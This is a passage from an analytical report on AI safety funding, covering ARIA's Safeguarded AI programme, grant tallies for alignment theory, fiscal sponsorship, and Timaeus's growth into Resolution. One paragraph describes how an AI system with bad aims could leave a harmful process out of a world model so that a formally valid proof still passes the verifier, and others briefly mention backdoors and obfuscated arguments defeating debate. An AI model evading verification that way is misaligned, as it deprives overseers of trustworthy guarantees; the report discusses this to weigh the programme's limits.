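Applications could run to 50 pages, covering research, legal structure and finance. ARIA offered to pay up to five teams to work on theirs for three and a half months, which was much more support than most competitions described so far gave applicants. The deadline was 1 October 2025, and ARIA expected to choose a winner by December.

ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought companies would soon develop many of the needed abilities anyway, so a separate team would add much less. He told colleagues ARIA would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

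The decision probably saved money, if Dalrymple was right about the companies. A conventional funder might have completed the competition because it had promised to. But the applicants had little warning, and they had spent months designing institutions that would now not be built. ARIA's method lets it correct a mistaken plan easily, but also makes it hard for anyone else to rely on its plans.

### New aims and a new director

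By May 2026 Dalrymple had become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann had replaced him as programme director. She had helped run the programme since before it began and had also co-founded PIBBSS, which supports theoretical researchers.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis, moved the £18 million into software and theory, which ARIA now calls "tooling". ARIA does not say how much of the money went to theorists. It had allocated all of the tooling money by May 2026, so mathematicians outside the programme had nothing to apply for.

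Ammann said the aims changed because AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected and an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The lower chance of an agreement affected the purpose of the whole programme, because Dalrymple had hoped that governments and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. He thought people believed this would take about 30 years of research and preserve 3% of the profit from unrestricted AI, which made it a poor bargain. He argued that if a successful demonstration persuaded them it would take 13 years and preserve 6%, cooperation could become the rational choice.

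These figures came from a simplified model, not measurements. The plan needed companies to hold back powerful systems long enough for the alternative to be built. When ARIA explained its later changes on its *Safeguarded AI* website, it said that events had disproved its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

ARIA therefore dropped the planned second phase for power grids, supply chains and other physical systems. It let the existing teams finish and considered extensions for a few of them. Most of the new money for applications went to cybersecurity instead, with £22 million for eight projects. These range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

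ARIA has a rolling call on its *Safeguarded AI* website for more teams to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team then attacks their software. The work suits security engineers and specialists in proving software correct, but there is little for researchers studying the goals of idealised agents to apply for.

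The published sums exceed the budget. The planned awards for theory, software and social questions, the £18 million for tooling and the £22 million for cybersecurity add up to £63 million, not including funding for the nine applications teams. ARIA may have spent less than planned on some parts, counted some money twice, or increased the budget.

Dalrymple's interests have since moved further from the original thesis. According to the Cognitive Revolution podcast *Alignment with Awakening*, he has lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5%. He now looks for safety partly in moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, which advanced AI systems might come to recognise. ARIA kept the tooling contracts and their funding unchanged when he stepped down, so the mathematicians kept their grants.

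### Can anyone write down the world?

The main objection to the programme, which Dalrymple's thesis acknowledges, is that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. The power grid is an easier case because engineers already have equations for it. Guaranteeing the safety of an AI system that advises someone on whether to leave a marriage would require a world model that predicts how the advice changes two people's lives and a specification that defines harm to them, and no existing science can supply either.

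His first answer was to keep the applications narrow. He looked for areas that scientists understand in principle and can measure in detail, and where small differences at the start do not make every prediction useless. Experts and AI systems would write the models together, and people would audit them. ARIA's mathematicians only had to supply the language for writing the models. This is a good answer for grids and supply chains, but it excludes most of what people ask AI systems to do today.

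It is also much less convincing for Dalrymple's most ambitious goal, a combined model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. People could not write such a model by hand, so AI systems would have to write most of it. A system with bad aims could then leave out the process it meant to use to cause harm. The proof would still be valid, and the verifier would accept it. Ammann acknowledges that as AI systems produce more proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions behind them. ARIA is paying for tools that help people find hidden assumptions, but these tools can more easily reveal a doubtful assumption than a missing process.

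Defenders can also reply that a guarantee can cover a class of models, so no single model has to be perfect. In the grid example, the engineers could allow for standard deviations up to 50 MW, and the guarantee would still hold in the heatwave. But the highest load that the gatekeeper accepts would fall from about 888 MW to 814 MW, even on ordinary days. Widening the class further makes the guarantee safer but the system less useful, and with a wide enough class no action would pass.

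Dalrymple suggested judging harm to people by comparing what the AI does with what would have happened if it had done nothing. A specification might limit the probability that someone suffers an injury they would otherwise have avoided. This cleverly avoids listing everything that people value, but it still requires a definition of injury, which is easier for a broken leg than for a false belief. It also sets a low standard, because an AI system that let a preventable blackout happen would have caused no injury by this definition.

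The move to cybersecurity avoids much of the problem. A program is already a precise object, so verifying it requires far less guesswork about the world. Evidence that the approach works for software comes from HACMS, an earlier American defence programme in which verified components of real vehicles, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by security experts. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive. AI may make such proofs practical for ordinary software, which would be valuable as AI systems get better at breaking into computers.

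But success with software would be weak evidence that anyone can write a usable model of a hospital or an epidemic. Ammann suggests in her thesis that for subjects such as climate and ecology, where scientists are unsure what causes what, verification may have to show that a model is consistent rather than correct. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so a proof based on it would give much weaker protection than Dalrymple originally wanted.

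Ammann hopes to return to physical systems as the tools improve. In May 2026 she had not decided whether to open another applications call in 2027. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

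## How much reached theoretical and independent researchers

ARIA's planned £5.4 million is the largest sum any of these funders has set aside for theory, but only two of its 22 theory projects went to independent researchers. Jaan Tallinn has funded less theory, but a good part of that money went to independent researchers. The funders describe their grants differently and most don't report theory separately, so comparing them requires applying the same rule to each list of grants.

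### One rule for every list

An award counts as theory here if the recipient mainly produces definitions, proofs or formal models that bear on alignment. Many lists of awards give only a name, and those awards are classified by the recipient's known work.

The main count includes two borderline organisations. Timaeus builds on singular learning theory but also runs many experiments, and the Topos Institute develops category theory that has many uses besides alignment. A wider count adds organisations that support theorists among others, and awards whose titles suggest theoretical work but don't confirm it.

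An award counts as going to an individual if its title names a person or describes one person's work or travel, and doesn't refer to an organisation, a university laboratory or an event. Teams of two or three people should be in the same column, but funders seldom publish team sizes, so the column omits most of these teams.

| Funder and period | Total | Theory, main count | Theory, wider count | Individuals, any subject |
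|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | $9.62 million | $1.16 million (12.0%) | $1.82 million (18.9%) | About $3.4 million (35%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, late 2023 | $9.16 million | $0.45 million (4.9%) | $0.65 million (7.1%) | None |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34.33 million | $2.29 million (6.7%) | $4.18 million (12.2%) | $0.69 million (2.0%) |
| Manifund, 2025 cycle | $1.98 million | $0.13 million (6.7%) | $0.18 million (8.9%) | At least $0.12 million (6%) |
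| AI Safety Fund, second round | $5.2 million | None | About $0.5 million (9%) | None |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Roughly £1.4 million or more (5%) | Roughly £2.1 million or more (8%) | None known |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, as planned | £59 million | £5.4 million (9%) | Unknown | About £0.5 million (1%) |

The table omits Schmidt Sciences' first 27 projects because there is no breakdown by project. Including the 20 Systemic Safety Grants that UK AISI announced would not change the theory columns.

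The rows should not be added together, because ARIA and Schmidt Sciences also fund the Alignment Project, and Tallinn contributed to the AI Safety Fund. The Lightspeed figure includes $55,000 for Orthogonal that a Speculation Grant replaced.

Excluding the AI Safety Fund, whose calls ruled out most theory, the main counts all fall between about 5% and 12%. That range is narrow for funders that choose so differently, but the Alignment Project's figure is a minimum, and the true figure could be much higher.

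### The nine theory recipients of 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list is the most detailed, so it is the best place to check the rule. The main count has nine recipients.

| Recipient | Recommended | Speculation Grant | Matching Pledge | Charity receiving the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $20,000 | None | Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Ashgro, half each |
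| Timaeus | $276,000 | $70,000 | $206,000 | Its own |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | $200,000 | None | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two awards) | $244,000 | $20,000 | None | Ashgro |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | $130,000 | None | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Topos Institute | $220,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | Its own |
| James Payor | $202,000 | $210,000 | None | Good Forever Foundation |
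| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | $140,000 | $50,000 | None | Ashgro |
| Live Theory | $128,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 | Epistea |

The fund recommended $2.29 million for these nine in total, only slightly more than it recommended for the AI Futures Project alone. About $0.3 million of that was in Matching Pledges, so the nine could count on roughly $2 million.

Wentworth, Lorell and Payor are the only people on the list with awards in their own names, and all three are theorists. None of their $690,000 depended on outside donations. They got most of it quickly because Speculation Grants covered 77% of what the fund recommended for them, compared with about a fifth across the whole list. The Eisenstat Research Program received only $20,000 of its $593,000 early.

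The program is also named after a researcher, and counting it as an individual's award would raise the total for individuals to $1.28 million. If CORAL, Live Theory and the Agent Foundations Field Network also have three people or fewer, counting them too would bring the total to $1.80 million, or 5.2% of the round.

The synthetic mean Recommender supplied 22% of the money for Eisenstat, Wentworth, Lorell and Payor, twice the share it supplied across the whole round, even though averaging can penalise work that few evaluators can follow. Two of the twelve Recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and know this kind of work well, which may have helped. The split by Recommender is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that these four depended on a single eccentric supporter. The Fairness Track gave nothing to any of the nine.

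### How the doubtful cases move the result

Excluding Timaeus and Topos lowers the 2025 figure to $1.80 million. The main count for the fund's late 2023 round consists entirely of Timaeus, Topos and a summit on singular learning theory, so under a strict rule the fund's own evaluators recommended nothing for theory in that round.

A wider count includes PIBBSS and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which both support theorists among other researchers. Including them brings the 2025 total to $4.01 million, or 11.7%, but $1.3 million of the $1.72 million they add was in Matching Pledges. The wider count also includes two smaller organisations: the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), with $82,000, and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, with $85,000.

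The largest doubtful case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with $1.61 million. It became known for its work on agent foundations, but by 2025 it worked mainly on policy and warning the public, so both counts exclude it. Including it would make the share 16.9%.

The main count for Lightspeed consists of Orthogonal ($493,000), "Hebbar Cognition Theory" ($269,200), "Payor Alignment Research" ($266,000), "Jha Agent Foundations Research" ($100,400) and Timaeus ($29,400). The wider count adds mainly ALTER and ACS, plus three small awards for work on agency and on how models develop during training.

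Six awards on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of Lightspeed awards, worth $584,200, have labels too vague to classify. For example, "Carey AI Safety Research" ($191,000) and "Wang AI Safety Research" ($244,500) could be theory or experiments. If all six were theoretical, the wider share would reach 25%. Payor's award has an equally vague label, and it counts as theory only because his work is well known.

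Four projects on Manifund's list count as theory: research on acausal interactions ($80,000), a project to synthesise "standalone world-models" ($40,000), work on rationality and training dynamics ($10,000) and a seminar series on guaranteed safe AI ($2,000). Acausal interactions occur between agents that cannot affect one another but can reason about what the others will do. If this research is instead considered decision theory with little bearing on alignment, Manifund's theory share falls from 6.7% to 2.6%.

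The main count includes no theory funding from the AI Safety Fund. The wider column includes half a million dollars for the University of Toronto's project on how sanctions regulate groups of language models. This figure is the average award in the second round, used as a stand-in for the project's own award. None of the other project titles that the Frontier Model Forum announced comes close to theory.

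The Alignment Project is the hardest to judge. Of the 11 projects described earlier, four are mainly theoretical and three more are statistical. Canada is paying C$165,000 (about £90,000) for each of three of these seven. If the other four received the average of £450,000, the seven cost about £2.1 million, but this leaves out 49 other projects. If the 11 were typical, more than a third of the £27 million went to theory, and AISI would be a larger source than ARIA. They may well not be, because UK AISI picked three of them to illustrate the range of its grants, and universities chose to publicise most of the rest.

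ARIA's 9% depends on a broad definition of alignment theory. Counting only agent foundations would leave little besides Vanessa Kosoy's project, which would account for roughly £245,000 if it received an average award. An unknown part of the £18 million that ARIA moved into software and theory could raise the total.

The kind of work each funder supports matters more than the exact percentages. Tallinn's money is mainly relevant to readers who want more work on idealised agents, and the two British agencies to those who want more mathematics of any kind.

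### Individuals on the lists

Lightspeed stands out in the last column. It gave about $3.4 million in awards made in individuals' names, although this includes $404,200 for litigation, which probably paid for more than one person. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, held at almost the same time with the same main donor, made no awards in an individual's name, partly because people who had just received money from Lightspeed needed the fund's money less.

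Lightspeed never ran again, and two years later the fund recommended $690,000 for individuals. For theorists, this roughly replaced the $636,000 that Hebbar, Payor and Jha had received in total from Lightspeed. Lightspeed had also paid individuals to work on interpretability, forecasting, policy and translation, but the fund's 2025 list has no grants for such work under a person's name. Some of those people may have found jobs or joined groups on the list. Experimental researchers can find jobs more easily than theorists, which might explain why the theorists were the ones still applying.

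Manifund's $0.12 million is certainly too low, because most titles on its list describe a project but don't state how many people work on it. The figure covers only the obvious cases, such as a three-month career change, a few months of contributing to testing software, and students' trips to conferences.

### Getting paid without an employer

Winning a grant and being able to receive it are separate problems for an independent researcher. The rules differ a good deal.

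| Funder | Can an independent researcher apply? | Usual time to a decision and payment |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Yes, with a fiscal sponsor already arranged | Speculation Grant: about a month, then 20 business days. Main round: several months |
| Lightspeed Grants | Yes, with a sponsor arranged afterwards | 60 days promised, often longer |
| Manifund | Yes, and Manifund acts as sponsor | One to two weeks once a regrantor agrees |
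| AI Safety Fund | Yes, in the call on AI agents | About ten months from deadline to award in the second round |
| AISI's Challenge Fund | No | Up to ten weeks, then monthly in arrears |
| Alignment Project | Yes, but a host organisation must receive the money | Eight to ten weeks planned, then monthly in arrears |
| Joint call on multi-agent safety | Yes, with a sponsor or non-profit host before payment | Decisions in the autumn after an August deadline |
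| ARIA's theory call | Yes | Six weeks planned, then up to eight for a contract |

The Challenge Fund is the only one that completely excludes independent researchers, because UK AISI limited it to people based at universities and non-profits. For the Alignment Project, UK AISI said that teams of one or two could apply and that it had no preference for larger ones. But a grant cannot pay for training, because AISI expects the team to have the skills already, so a mathematician who needs six months to learn the field would have to find that money elsewhere. If a project cannot be finished, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of it back unless there is a good reason. A failed proof should count as a good reason, but relying on that is riskier for someone without an employer.

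Funders also use "independent" in two ways. OpenAI, which gave to the Alignment Project to support independent research, uses it to mean outside the leading AI companies, so a university professor counts. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two of the 60 grants, and one professor, Ben Van Roy, takes part in both. His model of misalignment is the sort of theory that had few funders in 2022, but he has a permanent job, so the grants don't help researchers without one.

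The joint call on multi-agent safety has more favourable terms, but one rule may hurt unknown theorists. Reviewers will not accept letters of support, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's page on the call. This spares applicants some work and reduces the advantage of having well-known contacts. But positive references were a large part of why the Long-Term Future Fund supported Kosoy, and a reviewer on the joint call would have only the proposal and a publication list.

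Payments to institutions outside the United States can take even longer. Before Schmidt Sciences can pay one, an outside service has to confirm that the institution is equivalent to an American charity. Schmidt Sciences covers the cost, but a new check can take up to 90 days, so an independent researcher hosted by a small European charity might have a grant approved in October and not be paid until January.

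### What a fiscal sponsor does

A fiscal sponsor receives the money, signs the grant agreement, checks that the spending fits its charitable purposes, pays the researcher and keeps the records. The arrangement exists largely because of tax law. Without a sponsor, a theorist usually cannot receive money from a donor-advised fund.

Administering grants is tedious enough that funders avoid it too. According to Manifund, the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that "Sending money is terrible" after the first round of his small-grants programme, ACX Grants, and had Manifund make the payments in later rounds.

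Seven of the nine theory recipients in 2025 relied on an outside charity as a sponsor. The exceptions were Timaeus and Topos, though Timaeus had used Ashgro as its sponsor in 2023. Ashgro was due to handle about $1.6 million from the 2025 round for seven projects, including three of the nine theory recipients. Lightcone was due to handle another $1.2 million for four projects that were not its own.

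Relying on a few sponsors is convenient, because a sponsor that already knows the donor's paperwork can take on a new project quickly. But it also means that many people depend on a few small organisations. A failure like the Meridian Institute's could delay the salaries of several theorists, and Lightcone has itself had trouble finding funders.

Sponsors commonly charge 5% to 10% of the money they receive. On Wentworth's $258,000, that would be $13,000 to $26,000, or one or two months' pay if the whole two-year grant went to his salary. The actual fee is between him and Lightcone. An applicant who forgets to budget for the fee ends up with less salary.

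Some funders limit or absorb this cost. Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs at 10% of the whole project, so a sponsor's fee may use up the whole allowance. The Alignment Project pays a host's reasonable costs for finance, legal and personnel staff on top of the researcher's salary, but it pays in arrears. If a researcher costs £5,000 a month and the funder pays for each month's work a month after it ends, the host has to find about £10,000 before the first payment, which could strain a small charity with several such researchers.

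### Who received a second grant

Tallinn paid for both Lightspeed and the 2025 round, so comparing the two lists shows who kept his support. The figures below combine Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for 2023, and include Speculation Grants where they replaced a smaller award.

| Recipient | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| James Payor | $266,000 | $210,000 |
| Orthogonal | $713,000 | Not listed |
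| Hebbar | $269,200 | Not listed |
| Jha | $100,400 | Not listed |
| Timaeus | $455,400 | $276,000, of which $206,000 conditional |
| PIBBSS | $186,000 | $1,014,000, of which $994,000 conditional |
| ACS | $243,500 | $706,000, of which $306,000 conditional |
| ALTER | $339,900 | $82,000, of which $22,000 conditional |
| Topos Institute | $70,000 | $220,000, of which $20,000 conditional |

All five established organisations returned in 2025. Of the three individuals and Orthogonal, only Payor did. Nine cases are too few to prove much, but the pattern is unsurprising. An organisation has staff to write the next application and can survive a bad year by shrinking, while a person who runs out of money has to find other work.

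Payor did about as well as an individual could hope to under this system. If these awards were his only income, the first had to last until the second, which comes to about $133,000 a year before any sponsor's fee. He also had to persuade mostly different evaluators the second time.

Orthogonal had the largest theory award of 2023 and is not on the 2025 list. It seems unlikely that the list left out an award to Orthogonal. The fund says the list contains only "most" of its final recommendations, but the 88 listed awards add up to $34.3 million, the full announced total, so a missing award would have to be outside that total. The list doesn't show whether Orthogonal applied and was rejected, found another funder or stopped working. The same is true of Hebbar and Jha, and these lists don't distinguish researchers who take jobs at AI companies from those who leave the field.

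Kosoy kept her research going by moving between funders. The Long-Term Future Fund supported her from 2020, ARIA then paid for a project through ALTER that has since closed, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 for CORAL, the laboratory she leads. No single funder supported her continuously, but together they came fairly close. It helped that each had someone willing to take her mathematics seriously, or to trust people who did.

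Joseph Bloom had a similar experience in technical work. He received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and through Manifund, as well as $52,000 from Lightspeed's second tranche for "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study". The known total was about $152,000, and none of these sources would have supported him for very long alone. Short grants worked for him as a bridge to a job at AISI, and his software gave employers something to judge. Far fewer jobs exist for someone who proves theorems about idealised agents.

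Neither Wentworth nor Lorell was on the late 2023 lists, so their 2025 awards may be new support from Tallinn, or he may have resumed funding them after a period when someone else did.

### Gaps and short contracts

Three applications on Manifund's 2025 list sought money to keep existing projects going. The title of Apart Research's appeal begins "Funding ends June 2025", and Lyptus Research and the interpretability tool TransformerLens asked for "bridge funding". The three received about $283,000, or 14% of everything the regrantors gave in that cycle, and none of them was doing theory. A regrantor who can pay within a week is well placed to fill such gaps, but the programme was meant to find new projects.

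Short contracts cause trouble even for people with employers. The Alignment Project generally recommended projects of six to 24 months, but only four to six months for projects that UK AISI funded directly. At UK AISI's question session in August 2025, one applicant objected that work was supposed to start about two weeks after the agreement, so any delay in recruiting would leave less time for the project. UK AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetable and that it would not reject a strong proposal for this reason alone. This is reasonable, but a new researcher is still being offered a short post. Few people would move to another city for six months, and that is very little time to learn an unfamiliar area of mathematics and prove something in it.

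Besides funding, UK AISI offered grantees an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with throughout the project. Someone working alone on a new theory may need this as much as a salary, because so few people can point out a mistake early.

Good support can also free researchers from worrying about money. Manifund quotes a member of the research company Ink & Switch as saying that the company's $400,000 loan let the team concentrate on its work "instead of constantly juggling cash-flow". Manifund had an interest in quoting a satisfied borrower, and Ink & Switch expects to earn enough to repay the loan. A theorist has nothing to sell, so they would need a longer grant to get the same security. Among the programs here that take applications from individuals, the joint call on multi-agent safety comes closest to offering this, with projects of up to two years, but Schmidt Sciences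 normally commits the money one year at a time.

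## From first grant to large institution: Timaeus, Resolution and the largest donor

Timaeus began in August 2023 as a six-month research project with a grant from Manifund's regrantors. Three years later it merged into Resolution, a new organisation with $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Few theoretical groups have moved so smoothly from one funder to the next, and Manifund cites Timaeus as proof that small early grants work.

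### What Timaeus studies

A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Each possible setting of the weights is like a point in a landscape whose height is the network's error, and training moves the network towards low ground. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, studies the shape of that low ground. In a wide valley the weights can change a good deal without affecting what the network does, while in a narrow one a small change increases the error noticeably. The learning coefficient measures how wide a valley is, with lower values for wider valleys, which correspond to simpler solutions.

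The shape matters because learning trades accuracy against simplicity. In Watanabe's theory, an idealised learner that has seen *n* examples selects the solution with the lowest value of *nL* + *λ* log *n*, where *L* is the average error and *λ* is the learning coefficient. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has an error of 0.10 and a coefficient of 30. After 10,000 examples, the simple solution scores about 1,192 and the complex one 1,276, so the learner selects the simple one. After 40,000 examples, the scores are about 4,506 and 4,318, so it selects the complex one. The switch comes at about 20,000 examples, and researchers call it a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

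Timaeus looks for such transitions while a network is training, an approach it calls developmental interpretability. If dangerous abilities or goals also form in transitions, a developer might detect them forming and intervene. When it launched in October 2023, Timaeus acknowledged that nobody knew how common transitions were or whether they were a good target for alignment research.

The early results were encouraging but limited. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a funding proposal from 2024, reports sharp transitions in very small models and gentler stages in larger ones. In some of these stages the error barely moved while the learning coefficient fell substantially, so the coefficient registers changes that the error misses. It is harder to say whether it can register a dangerous change. Adam Gleave, who supported the proposal, said he did not understand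 the theory well enough to judge it. He was somewhat sceptical because he had seen other elegant approximations explain little about real networks.

### Three years of grants

Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd gave the project its first money. Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland, who led the project. In its Manifund proposal, the team promised to find out within six months whether the approach was viable. The team had no other funding yet, though it had applied to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

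| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Late 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed | About $455,000 |
| 2024 | Donors on Manifund's site | $80,680 |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | $1,557,000 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $276,000, of which $206,000 conditional |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million conditional |

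The table omits contributions from the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF and AISI. The amount the largest donor gave in 2025 is also uncertain. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two grants in January totaling $1,557,000, whereas Manifund (2026) lists grants of $2 million and $1.5 million that year. The $1.5 million is probably the January total, in which case Coefficient Giving may have added $2 million later.

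In 2024 Timaeus had about six and a half full-time staff and enough money to last until 1 January 2025. It asked for $670,000 through Manifund to carry out four projects and received 12% of that. When it closed the grant in August 2026, Timaeus reported that it had never started the project on how long prompts can defeat a model's safeguards. It had also not built the planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, though another researcher had completed something similar. The other two projects changed and contributed to later papers, one of which AISI funded.

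A funder that paid only for promised results would have considered this a poor return, but Timaeus also extended its measurements to models with billions of parameters in 2024. By the end of the year it had eight staff and around $2.5 million for 2025. Open Philanthropy's January grants covered general running costs, so the group could drop a project when a better one appeared. ARIA gave its theorists similar freedom.

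### The claimed 53-fold return

Manifund calculates what its regrantors would have earned if their grant to Timaeus had been an investment in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrantors' grant would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that all of Manifund's regrantors had given since 2023.

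Manifund calls 20% conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The figure is still a guess, and modest changes to the assumptions remove the surplus.

| Assumption | Multiple | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the full $160 million | 53 | $7.6 million |
| 20% of the unconditional $108 million | 36 | $5.2 million |
| 10% of the full $160 million | 27 | $3.8 million |
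| 20% of the full $160 million, with dilution | 27 | $3.9 million |

The last row accounts for dilution, which Manifund leaves out. When a start-up raises more money, it sells new shares, so earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Timaeus raised money again in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and Manifund assumes that it would have sold the same share of itself each year. If that share were a fifth, the three rounds would have cut the first investors' stake to 51% of its original size.

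A larger problem is that the $160 million is money another donor has agreed to spend, not yet a benefit. Share prices at least reflect investors' estimates of future profit. If Resolution spent the whole grant and learned nothing, Manifund's calculation would still show a 53-fold return. The calculation measures how well the regrantors predicted Coefficient Giving's later choices, a useful skill for a small donor, rather than how much they made AI safer.

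Manifund also chose this example, like its other successes, in hindsight. Comparing one success with the cost of every regrant reasonably answers that objection, since the total includes the failures. But the comparison works only if the regrant caused the success, and Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, thought Timaeus would probably have found its other funding anyway. If the chance of that was, for example, 80%, the regrantors could claim credit for a fifth of the $7.6 million, about $1.5 million, plus the value of the earlier start.

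Hoogland makes a good case that the earlier start was valuable. He told Richardson that the grant let the team begin months sooner, and he was fairly sure that making it public helped persuade the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. The timing supports him, because Lightspeed was late in confirming its main grants that August and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money came in the autumn. Giving a group that later produced usable methods a head start of several months looks like a good use of $143,200, even without applying a multiplier.

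Manifund goes further and argues that starting a safety project three months earlier could matter a great deal. It cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when AI research becomes fully automated. But a project that gained time in 2023 can easily lose it before then through a gap in funding, slow hiring or an unproductive research direction.

One commenter on the post proposed a simpler way to reward early donors: when a large funder later supports the same group, part of its grant would repay the small donor. Open Philanthropy would have returned $143,200 to Manifund in 2025, which the regrantors could have spent on another new project. The rule would avoid the need to guess how much of Resolution's success to credit to Timaeus. It would also discourage funders from waiting for each other, because a small donor who expected Coefficient Giving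 to fund a group eventually would have a reason to go first.

### Coefficient Giving's larger bets

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical safety research, with about $40 million to spend. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy's technical alignment grants in 2024 came to $12 million. Most of the 21 subjects in the call were experimental, but a few were open to theoretical work, including the study of why training favours some solutions over others.

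Most of the grants that followed were of ordinary academic size. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes one of $412,500 over two years to make AI agents safer and more reliable. The Resolution grant was about 388 times as large.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called the Resolution grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant is more than 13 times the 2024 estimate for the whole subject. The table compares it with the newer funders, using $1.34 to the pound.

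| Funder | Amount | Size of the Resolution grant by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's regrantors, 2023 to mid-2026 | $5.2 million | 31 times |
| AI Safety Fund, both rounds | $9.2 million | 17 times |
| Lightspeed Grants | $9.6 million | 17 times |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34.3 million | 4.7 times |
| Alignment Project, first round | $36 million | 4.4 times |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | $79 million | 2 times |

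The unconditional $108 million is about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed for all causes from 2022 to 2025. It is roughly eight times the theory funding in the newer funders' lists, by the main count used earlier, though the Alignment Project's true share may be much higher. This comparison exaggerates the gain for theory because Resolution will spend part of its money on experiments and computing, but even a third of the $108 million would be several times what the others are known to have paid for theory.

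Negotiations took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution, only about two weeks longer than the earlier median at the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grants were typically in the tens of thousands of dollars. A large donor can evidently move fast when it knows the people. Coefficient Giving already funded Timaeus, and Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, had been chief scientist at AISI and led research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

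Coefficient Giving is looking for more organisations on this scale. Through *Project Tailwind*, it is calling for founders to start "ambitious AI safety initiatives". The programme is better suited to someone who wants to build an institution than to a mathematician who wants two years to finish a proof.

### The case for one large theory organisation

Irving and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured university post to lead Timaeus's research, launched the new organisation in June 2026 with colleagues from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus. They first called it Sequent. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that they renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a software verification startup was already using the name. Resolution is both a method of generating proofs in logic and a way of smoothing out singular points in geometry, so the name covers both halves of the team.

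Its founders think AI companies test their models well in situations they control but have no principled reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Irving gave an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind project. The team had trained a model to avoid racist remarks when it answered factual questions, but when they later trained it to write poetry, it readily produced racist poems. The host objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving accepted that they might, but would not rely on it because nobody has data from systems more capable than people.

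Theorists can study such systems before they exist by describing an imagined superintelligent model mathematically and asking whether a method of supervising it would still work. Irving said no current method passes that test. Obfuscated arguments, for example, can defeat debate. They first appeared in experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems. Theorists can easily describe the problem formally but have not solved it.

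Resolution hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees, which show that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level with enough training and data. It plans to prove them under assumptions about how training works, and then bring actual training closer to those assumptions. It does not expect to prove them for real neural networks. Actual training could still differ greatly from the assumptions, so an engineer would have to judge how far a theorem applies to a particular model.

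The argument for a large institution starts from the idea that different theories can fill each other's gaps. Timaeus's work might show when during training a developer can most easily change a model, and research on debate might show what change to make, but neither would show both. Groups in separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years, and Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

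The founders also want AI systems to do much of the research. By 2026 such systems could run experiments and had produced new mathematics, including a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The founders argue that theory makes automation safer because a researcher with both an experimental result and a proof can use each to catch mistakes in the other. The researcher can then let more AI systems work at once without reading everything they produce.

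Automation is costly and needs access to the newest models, which companies may share only with organisations that have strong security. One large group can pay for that security once, instead of several small groups each paying for it. These costs help explain Resolution's spending, which would be $600,000 per person per year if 60 people used up the base grant in three years. Timaeus had perhaps $250,000 per person for 2025. Some of the difference is pay, which Resolution sets well above normal charity and university levels.

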